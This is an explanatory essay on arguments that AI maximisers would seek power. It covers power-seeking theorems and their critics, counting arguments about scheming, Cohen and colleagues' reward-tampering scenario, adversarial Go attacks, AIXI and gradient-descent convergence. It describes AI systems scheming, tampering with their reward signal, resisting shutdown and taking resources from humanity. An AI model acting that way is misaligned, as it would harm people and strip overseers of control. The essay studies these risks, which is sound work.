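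An agent that accepts every outcome but one is certain to get an acceptable outcome in the first position and gets one 5/6 of the time in the second. An agent that accepts only one outcome gets it 1/3 of the time in the first position and 1/2 of the time in the second. Which position is the more likely choice therefore depends on whether agents that accept many outcomes are more common than agents that accept few. The answer can differ even between distributions that treat all outcomes alike.

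The difficulty largely disappears if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser would do better in any other position, and most would do worse. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more predictive for an AI that could dominate the world than for an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want.

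Even absolute power needn't come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. But an AI that won such a contest could still use its power to keep everyone alive, so the argument for human extinction also needs a claim about which outcome the AI would choose.

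### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticizes these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that a case for catastrophe must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people find money useful, he notes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

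Thorstad raises five challenges to both Turner and colleagues' theorem and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regional model, in which an indifferent agent takes resources from the region where people live. One is premise shifting, or proving something other than what the case for catastrophe requires. The regional model is about trade-offs between regions, and he finds its conclusion plausible but hardly new, since everybody knew that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly if an AI is already doing something that people would want to stop.

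Thorstad's "wise fool problem" is that the agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh reasons against doing so. He also objects that the agents are amoral. Somebody who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral scores among these actions would rank one of the three bad ones highest, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to choose one.

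Thorstad's complaint about designer neutrality is that the theorems ignore the people who build AI. In the regional model's main example, each region has a weight, and he thinks designers could easily make the human region's weight large. The agent would then bring resources into that region instead of taking them out.

The last challenge is threat durability, whether a danger would survive a simple fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If agents really would go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict what they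 do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

Thorstad accepts that Turner and colleagues' work is more sophisticated than the regional model but thinks it has many of the same problems. He concludes that it would be a mistake to treat either as strong direct support for the argument that AI will seek power catastrophically.

### Can developers choose a safe objective?

The natural reply to the complaint about designer neutrality is that developers can't yet reliably choose a safe objective. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that nobody yet understands how to align highly intelligent agents with human interests. Tarsney describes a more modest version, in which developers might succeed but would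 struggle to be confident of it before releasing the system. He is unsure how hard alignment will be.

This is a good answer to Thorstad's suggestion about weights. In the regional model, somebody can set the weight on the human region directly. A trained network has no such setting, and developers influence its goals only indirectly, through the training objective. Thorstad also suggests having an AI estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore actions with too low an estimate. But a powerful maximiser searching through many actions could find catastrophic ones for which the estimate is mistakenly high.

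This reply concedes a lot, however, because the theorems describe what to expect if nothing is known about an AI's objective. Most of the case for catastrophe now has to rest on the claim that alignment is hard. Developers could also fail without ending up with a random objective, just as an archer who misses the bullseye is still much more likely to hit the target than a random spot far away. Whether a near miss would be good enough depends on whether the AI is wrong about how much people matter or about what a person is.

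### What training selects

Researchers also dispute whether the number of possible bad goals makes *scheming* likely. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. One argument, discussed in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that a schemer could have almost any goal while an AI that doesn't scheme must have a benign one, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope (2024) try to debunk this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

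The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. In the case of human survival, X is a goal that would kill us and Y is one that wouldn't. The dispute is about whether training gives us a strong reason to expect a Y.

Critics point out that a similar argument would predict that neural networks hardly ever work on new data. Suppose there are 20 possible inputs, each with a correct answer of yes or no, and a network trains on ten of them. There are 1,024 rules that give the right answer for all ten, but only 11 of those are also right about at least nine of the other ten inputs. If training picked at random among the rules that fit, it would find one of those 11 about 1% of the time. Networks are usually trained by *gradient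 descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters slightly to improve its score. They often do much better on new data than random picking would, so gradient descent must favour some rules over others.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that researchers have already worked hard to prevent networks from memorising their training data, and that nobody has solved scheming in the same way. Another commenter agreed with Belrose and Pope that giving every goal equal weight is a very bad model of training, and thought that even a looser version of the argument was weak evidence.

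In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible chains of amino acids in a protein, note that almost none do anything useful, and conclude that proteins could not have arisen by chance. This wrongly treats evolution as a random draw, and anyone who treats gradient descent as one makes the same mistake. But natural selection finds working proteins because whether they work affects survival. Likewise, training can favour a safe goal over a deadly one only if the difference affects training.

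The number of deadly goals still matters, but only in combination with how strongly training favours the safe ones. Suppose there are a thousand deadly goals for every safe one. If training is a million times likelier to produce any particular safe goal than any particular deadly one, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of safety. If it is only ten times likelier, the odds are a hundred to one against. Training may well make some goals far likelier than others when they lead to different behaviour during training. But when a deadly goal and a safe one lead to the same behaviour, they get the same score, and which one the network ends up with depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn.

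## Whether a best outcome exists and can be found

The argument from the optimum depends on an AI's objective having a best feasible outcome. But some objectives have no highest achievable score, and many others have one that no computer could find. This doesn't necessarily make people safer, because an AI could kill everyone while pursuing higher scores, even if it never reaches an optimum or none exists.

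### When a maximum exists

If a finite list of numbers describes each outcome, the extreme value theorem gives conditions that guarantee that some feasible outcome attains the highest score. At least one outcome must be feasible. The set of feasible outcomes must be bounded, so that every number in the list stays within fixed limits, and closed, so that the set includes its edges. The score must be continuous, which means that it has no sudden jumps.

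Suppose an AI controls only a dial, and its score is the dial's setting. If the dial runs from 0 to 1, the best setting is 1. If the dial can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, there is always a higher setting, so none is best. The supremum of the scores is 1, but no setting attains it. If the dial has no upper end, the score can grow without limit, so there is no best setting either. And if the dial does reach 1, but a fuse blows there and the score drops to zero, there is again no best setting, because the score keeps rising as the dial approaches 1.

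The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem with "EverBetter wine". *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) mentions it among several puzzles about infinite choices. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every day it stays unopened. Suppose the wine scores *n*/(*n* + 1) if the owner drinks it on day *n*, which gives 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Drinking the wine tomorrow is always better than drinking it today, so an owner who always takes the better option never drinks it and scores 0, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

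In another of the puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants to eat as much as she can, but she wants even more to stay in the Garden of Eden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. For each piece, she is better off taking it, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes them all, she loses the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when there are infinitely many options, rationality doesn't require taking every option that is better considered on its own.

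If Eve must decide one piece at a time, they think she needs a way to bind herself in advance, for example to stop after a million pieces. The binding has to be very reliable, because even with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. They think an Eve who can't bind herself, and whose present choice doesn't influence her later ones, rationally should take every piece, even though this ruins her, and they don't count this against ordinary decision theory. Meacham (2010) rejects that defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

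If no option has the highest expected score, the definition of a maximiser doesn't determine what the AI will do. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the benefit of extra years levels off, they can give only the vague advice to pick a large number. If it never levels off, they can rank the choices but not recommend one.

People near an AI are not much safer if its objective has no best outcome, or none that it can find. Suppose an AI can use each year either to make paperclips or to double its factories, and can keep doubling forever. Doubling for one more year always leads to more paperclips in the end, so no year is the best one to start making them. An AI that always keeps doubling never makes a paperclip, but it still covers Earth with factories.

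An objective with no upper limit creates another difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it will trade a sure gain for a tiny chance of a big enough one. They argue that such a theory prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. An AI with an objective of this kind might put all of Earth's resources into a one-in-a-trillion chance that some unknown physics allows endless paperclips. Beckstead and Thomas add that it's unclear how much this matters in ordinary situations.

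The usual remedy is to allow only scores with an upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to require this of rational agents, because some preferences that seem perfectly coherent need scores without one. Their example is a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough.

### Does a finite universe restore the maximum?

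If there are only finitely many feasible outcomes, one of them must have the highest score, whether or not the score is continuous. Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits of information in its matter, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity is included. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states, as *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* explains, so 10⁹⁰ bits allow 2 to the power of 10⁹⁰ states, which is a huge but finite number.

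Lloyd's figures cover the universe up to the present, but an objective may also depend on what happens later. If the future is endless, there can be infinitely many possible histories even if only finitely many states are possible at any one moment. An AI that assigned even a 1% probability to an endless future in which it could keep raising its score would face the wine drinker's problem in that 1% of cases.

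The AI's own limits give a firmer reason to expect a maximum. A computer whose plans can be at most a thousand bits long can produce only finitely many of them. If each plan's expected score is a definite number, at least one plan has the highest. So an AI can have a best plan even if the world has no best outcome, and people's safety depends on the plan.

### Goals that are never fully secured

In the glass of water example from *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, an AI that wants to keep the glass full can always make success a little more likely. Suppose each unit of resources halves the remaining risk, so that *n* units give the glass a probability of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of staying full. Ten units give a probability of about 0.999, and twenty give about 0.999999. No amount gives a probability of 1, so if resources were unlimited, there would be no best plan.

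When resources are limited, a best plan exists, and it uses all of them. If the AI can reach 100 units and people need one of them to live, leaving them that unit lowers the AI's probability of achieving its objective by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An AI that maximises this probability and is indifferent to human survival takes the unit even though the gain is that small.

People are better off if no optimum exists. If there were always another unit elsewhere, the AI could achieve any probability short of 1 without taking people's units. The danger returns if the AI can't get to the other units in time. It can reach only a limited number at any moment, and an earthquake might tip the glass over tomorrow.

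Any limit set by rounding depends on whether the programmer stores the probability or the risk, and it would be unwise to let human survival depend on that choice. A computer that stores probabilities in the standard 64-bit format can't distinguish 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ from 1, so after 54 units the program would register no gain from another one. If it stored the risk instead, the same format could represent values as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴.

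A time limit on the goal helps more. *Most Functions* considers an AI that has to keep the glass full for five minutes and has no goal after that. The paper concedes that five minutes may be too short for any large-scale plan, but argues that the best plan could still include destroying everything within range except the facility that holds the glass.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that learns its goal from rewards. In the paper's main example, a box displays how well things are going in the world as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as its reward.

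The agent has to work out what earns reward. The reward might depend on the state of the world that the box reports, or on whatever number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed so far, so it has a reason to test them, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1, whatever is happening in the world. The agent can conclude that its makers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, no observation can refute that.

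From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera. That plan could fail if people took the paper away, a machine broke down or an asteroid hit the planet. More energy and defences always make the reward a little safer, but people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

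The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
- It weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its makers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses takes little away from either goal.
- If it has a rich enough range of actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
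- It can probably beat a weaker player at any game that it's possible to win.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fifth assumption fails for a system with only a few permitted actions. Internet access would give such a system many more. The last assumption covers the contest with people who try to take back control of the reward.

Critics have focused on whether a trained system would pursue reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. A reward optimiser trained to get pizza would choose the reward signal over the pizza. Turner doubts that training will usually produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those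 might be about pizza.

This is a serious objection to applying the argument to many of today's training methods, but Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust the system's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of its environment. An agent that compares plans by the reward it predicts for each is much closer to the agent Cohen and colleagues describe. They also discuss remedies such as imitating people, avoiding risk and optimising only for the near future, and have concerns about each.

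### More plans than anyone could check

An AI with a well-defined best plan still has to find it. Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. A plan made of 399 yes-or-no choices has 2³⁹⁹ versions, about 1.3 × 10¹²⁰, so a computer the size of the universe could not have checked them all by now. A computer a million times more powerful could check plans with only about 20 more choices.

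Having so many possible plans doesn't necessarily make the best one hard to find. If each of the 399 choices adds a separate amount to the score, the AI can settle them one at a time with 399 comparisons. The University of Waterloo's *US50K* gives the example of putting 50 words in alphabetical order. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible lists, but sorting produces the right one without trying them all. Search becomes hard when the best answer to one choice depends on many others.

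Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Some problems, such as filling in a large sudoku grid, have solutions that are quick to check but not obviously quick to find. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Finding the best parameters for even some very small neural networks is NP-hard, though that is a problem for training rather than planning.

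NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of finding exact answers in the worst case as problems grow. It does not determine how hard a particular problem of a particular size is, or how hard it is to find a nearly optimal answer.

### The travelling salesman

Some very large instances of NP-hard problems can still be solved exactly. One such problem is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route that visits every place on a list and returns to the start. In 2016, a team at Waterloo and elsewhere found the shortest route through 49,603 historic sites in the United States and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes is roughly a 3 followed by 211,367 zeroes.

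The team set upper and lower limits on the length of the shortest route. One program kept improving a real route, whose length was an upper limit because the shortest route could be no longer. Another program solved an easier problem in which the salesman can be split, with half of him taking one road and half taking another. Every real route is also allowed in the easier problem, so the shortest split route can't be longer than the shortest real one, and its length is a lower limit. The team then added rules that every real route obeys but many split routes break, which raised the lower limit.

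When progress slowed, the floor was 350,176,226 metres and the ceiling was 350,201,525, a gap of about 25 kilometres, or 0.007%. To close it, the team divided the routes into groups, such as those that go directly from site A to site B and those that don't, and computed a floor for each group. They could discard any group whose floor was at least as long as the route they already had.

| Places | Number | Result | Groups examined |
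|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | Solved exactly, 2016 | 830,505 |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | Solved exactly, 2025 | 2,121 |
| Points on a computer chip | 85,900 | Solved exactly, 2006 | 1,239 |
| Towns and cities worldwide | 1,904,711 | At most 0.0471% above the shortest | – |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | At most 0.00074% above the shortest | – |

The computer chip is still the largest case solved exactly, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, last updated in August 2022. The tour of Korean bars solved in 2025 is slightly smaller. For the world tour, the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a best length of 7,515,755,912 metres, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025 and which is 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The lower bound dates from 2007, so most of the gap of about 3,500 kilometres between it and Nagata's route may come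 from a weak bound rather than a poor route. The guarantee for the stars comes from the University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020).

The number of stops doesn't reliably predict how hard a tour is to solve. The Korean tour had 65% more stops than the American one, but it took about 44 years of total processor time, compared with 231 for the American tour, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The team had changed its methods, but it warns that it may have been lucky with the Korean map.

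Most of that work went into the proof. The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun received the Korean data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour found a route only 0.09% longer than the shortest. By the next day he had found the shortest route, although nobody could be sure it was the shortest until the computation finished months later. An AI does not need such a proof to find a good plan.

How hard it is to find a near-optimal answer depends on the problem. For salesman problems where the distance between two cities is the same in both directions, Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* reports that computer scientists have long had a method guaranteed to find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. For other NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another, even getting a rough approximation is NP-hard.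 A plan to take over a country is also much harder to score than a salesman's route, because scoring it means working out its consequences rather than adding up distances.

A commenter on *Most Functions* pointed out that maximising can be hard, using protein folding as an example. Simplified versions of that problem are NP-hard, but real proteins usually fold in seconds or less, and DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts many of their shapes accurately. Evolution kept proteins that fold reliably, so the ones in living things are not the worst cases, and AlphaFold learned from regularities in known examples. The author agreed with the commenter that reaching the global maximum would be infeasible for many functions, but didn't think the danger depended on reaching it.

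### Games without perfect play

In a game, the best outcome a player can reach also depends on an opponent. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved it after 18 years of work. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw. Their proof didn't have to cover every position, because a perfect player would never allow most of them to arise.

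Nobody has solved chess, which has something like 10⁴⁴ positions, or Go on a full-sized board, which has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Today's best programs for both games are far stronger than any human. The games are too large for people to play perfectly either, so to win, a program only has to make fewer and smaller mistakes than they do.

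Even if the best plan is too hard to find, an AI in a conflict with people could threaten human survival, because it would only need a better plan than theirs.

But superhuman programs can have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo didn't detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned this trick and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

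*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three ways to repair the weakness. Some repairs stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all the repaired programs.

These results are evidence against the last assumption in Cohen and colleagues' argument, that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player whenever winning is possible. KataGo lost those games even though it could certainly have won them. The results also give some reason to hope that a superintelligence would have blind spots. But the researchers could play a fixed copy of KataGo millions of times to find the weakness, and losing did them no harm. People fighting an AI for control of the world couldn't expect so many attempts, and the AI might find and correct its own weaknesses first.

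### Chaos

Go has exact rules, and both players can see the whole board. In the physical world, small errors can grow until prediction becomes impossible. Suppose that a pinball machine multiplies any error in the ball's position by ten at each bounce. A computer that knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, will be wrong by 10 centimetres after nine bounces. If it could measure a thousand times more precisely, it could predict only three more bounces.

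Systems that behave like this are *chaotic*. The atmosphere is one, and meteorologists think detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, whatever computer they use. Chaos therefore limits plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. For example, an AI can't release a butterfly today to make a storm sink a particular ship in ten years.

It could sink the ship in other ways, though. Controlling something often takes much less foresight than predicting it. A person can't predict where a pinball will be after twenty bounces but can pick it up and put it where they want it. A driver stays on the road by correcting small errors as they arise, without forecasting every gust of wind. An AI could respond to events in the same way, or choose plans that work in any weather.

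Unpredictability may even lead a maximiser to do more harm, because its score can rise when it removes whatever makes its results less certain, as with the widget factory.

### AIXI, the perfect agent

Marcus Hutter, one of the three researchers who made the reward argument, had earlier defined an ideal agent called *AIXI*. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way.

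Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter gets four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. One action earns a reward of 1 under the first program and nothing under the second, so its expected reward is 0.8. Another earns nothing under the first and 5 under the second, so its expected reward is 1, and AIXI chooses it.

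No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. But the work doubles with every extra bit of length, so testing all programs of up to 399 bits, about 50 characters of text, would again exceed Lloyd's limit on the number of steps the universe could have performed.

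AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody will ever build an AI that is optimal in its sense for every computable environment. A practical agent has to rely on shortcuts that work in the environments it meets. In 2011, Hutter and several colleagues published an approximation that learned to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. Such programs and human beings both fall infinitely short of AIXI in a mathematical sense, so uncomputability can't explain why machines would stop at or near the human level.

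### Whether complexity limits AI

Some writers have gone further and argued from complexity that AI can't become much more capable than people, because harder problems need so much more computing. The technologist Ramez Naam gave a version of this argument in 2014. In his example, designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*². An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a mind with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own, so each generation would be less of an advance than the last.

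The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen objects in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that arguments of this kind rely on many questionable premises and leave out extra resources, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage can bring.

Naam's calculation shows why the first two matter. It keeps effort fixed, but an AI can run on more computers or for longer. With four times the effort, it could design a mind twice as intelligent as the one it could design before, about 2.8 on the same scale, so its successor would be more intelligent than itself. A faster program has the same effect. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a program that runs a hundred times faster can handle problems ten times as large.

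Third, in a competition, a small advantage in each contest can add up over many. A side with a 60% chance of winning each contest has about a 98% chance of winning the majority of 101 independent contests. Even if complexity keeps an AI's advantage in each contest small, people could still lose nearly every long conflict with it. This assumes that the AI survives its early losses. If people could switch it off after a single defeat, an AI with a 60% chance of winning each contest wouldn't last long.

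The most interesting opposing argument comes from the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they argued that skill at long-range planning gives less of an advantage in a noisy world than on a chessboard. They expect that people aided by AI tools with only short-term goals could hold their own in a conflict with an AI that has long-term goals. Chaos gives their argument some support, because it limits how far ahead better calculation can improve a plan. But the argument holds only if the tools keep working for people and match the hostile AI at short-term tasks such as breaking into computers or designing weapons.

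The need for experiments might also slow an AI down. Calculation can't replace a measurement that nobody has made, and a drug trial takes time because human bodies take time to respond. This limits how fast an AI could gain new abilities more than how capable it could eventually become.

Gwern convincingly answers the claim that complexity theory rules out dangerous AI, but he doesn't show that such an AI is likely, or that every useful task gets easier with more intelligence. Some of the tasks that matter most for human survival may also not be hard search problems. For example, North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the nineteenth century. Hunters killed them for meat, loggers cut down the forests where they nested, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

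## Whether learning converges in real systems

Training a neural network is also a search, but over the network's parameter settings instead of plans. In large networks, the parameters usually keep changing until the developers end the run. If training always settled on the best setting, anyone who knew the training objective would know a good deal about how the finished network handles its training data.

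### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a network multiplies its input by its only parameter, *w*. It has one training example, with an input of 2 and a correct output of 6, so the best value of *w* is 3. The *loss*, a training score for which lower is better, is ½(2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the loss is 8.

The *gradient* is the slope of the loss. Here it is 2(2*w* − 6), which is −8 when *w* is 1, so the loss falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the *step size* or learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 2.88. The next step takes *w* to 2.28. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, so *w* converges on 3.

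With a step size of 0.6, the first step takes *w* to 5.8, further from 3 than it started, and every later overshoot is larger. With a step size of 0.5, *w* alternates between 1 and 5 forever. The loss is 8 at both values, so a chart of the loss would be flat even though *w* never settles.

A large network has billions of parameters, often called weights, and each training step adjusts all of them. Developers usually use *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and so adds noise to every step.

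### Minima, saddles and valleys

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. Gradient descent stops only at a *stationary point*, where the ground is level in every direction. That point could be the global minimum, a local minimum like the plan that scored 5 in the earlier example, or neither.

Suppose the network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, so the loss is ½(2*uv* − 6)². When *u* and *v* are both zero, the loss is 18 and its slope is zero. Raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss, but raising one and lowering the other increases it. This is a *saddle point*, like the top of a mountain pass. With small steps, gradient descent converges to it only if *v* starts as exactly −*u*, which a random start almost never produces. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that the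 starting points leading to certain more awkward saddles also have zero probability. Training can still spend a long time near a saddle, because the slopes there are small.

The two-parameter network has infinitely many global minima, because the loss is zero whenever *uv* = 3, for example at *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, or at *u* = 2 and *v* = 1.5. Large networks also have a great many directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, so even perfect training wouldn't lead to one particular set of weights.

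### A hard problem that rarely gets in the way

In theory, even tiny networks can be very hard to train. Blum and Rivest studied a network in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* in which two nodes read all the inputs and a third combines their answers. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-hard, like the travelling salesman problem, to decide whether some choice of weights fits all the training examples.

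The result concerns the worst case for a fixed network. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or a different way of presenting the inputs may make the same examples easy. Suppose the answer should be yes when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. No single node can compute this from *a* and *b* alone. But if the node also receives their product, the weighted sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 when the answer should be yes and 0 otherwise. A fast method can find the weights of a single node like this.

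Modern developers get a similar benefit by making networks much larger than fitting the data requires. According to *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (2020), training drives the loss to zero in sufficiently wide networks of one common design, and the weights move by an amount that doesn't grow with the width. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that every stationary point is a global minimum with zero loss in the limit of infinite width, but the proof assumes that training converges. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) claims that, for a restricted class of networks of ordinary size, a single random start is very likely to avoid all the bad local minima.

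These theorems explain why Blum and Rivest's result rarely stops anyone from training a useful network, but they don't show that a language model reaches its optimum. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and the same words can have several continuations. If "She ordered a" continues with "coffee" half the time and "tea" the other half, the best prediction gives each a probability of 50%, and the usual logarithmic loss is still about 0.69. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above zero, and nobody knows its exact value.

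### When the loss levels off but the weights don't

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested whether the weights of large networks settle. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In the standard procedure, the step size starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Within each period of constant step size, the loss levelled off, but the size of the gradient, which is zero at a stationary point, stayed roughly the same.

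They then tried constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for 90 epochs each. The gradient didn't approach zero in any of the runs, and smaller steps led to larger gradients. To check whether they had stopped too early, they continued the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs, but saw no clear progress after about the 50th epoch. The language model Transformer-XL behaved the same way.

The exception was a network trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images. The network could fit its training data almost perfectly, and its gradient went to zero. Non-convergence is therefore common in large runs, but some neural networks do converge.

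Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the average change in the loss per step shrinks towards zero as training continues, even if the weights never settle. The proof doesn't establish how low the loss gets. A network's loss can stop falling on average even though the network isn't at any kind of minimum, as happened with the parameter that jumped between 1 and 5.

A trained network's behaviour may be steadier than its weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) reports that some statistics of what a network has learned can settle into the same distribution from different starting points, even while the weights keep changing. However, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the accuracy of image classifiers was fairly stable while their answers for particular images varied a lot. For a system that could do serious harm,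 behaviour in a few unusual cases may matter more than average accuracy.

### The edge of stability

Noise from random batches can keep weights moving, but they can also keep moving without it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used all the training data at every step and measured the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. If the loss were a simple bowl, gradient descent would be stable only while the sharpness stayed below 2 divided by the step size. The one-parameter network has a curvature of 4, so its step size limit is 0.5, which is where *w* began to jump back and forth.

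In one experiment, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. After about 215 more steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, the weights would have diverged, but here the loss began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed close to the threshold. In a similar run, they cut the step size, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300.

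Very small steps could avoid this regime, but training then took much longer, needing 3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one comparison. Proofs of convergence often assume such small steps. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025), for example, requires a step size below a limit that shrinks as the inputs and initial weights grow.

Later theory explains why the weights don't diverge. When the sharpness is above the threshold, the weights bounce between the walls of a valley with growing swings, which on average push them towards places where the valley is wider. The sharpness then falls below the threshold, the swings shrink, and the weights drift back towards sharper regions. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) separates the bouncing, this stabilising cycle and the slow drift along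 the valley. If the valley is ten thousand times steeper across than along its floor, the weights bounce at every step, each cycle takes on the order of 100 steps, and the drift takes on the order of 10,000. Berthier describes these results as well-supported conjectures because the method doesn't bound its errors.

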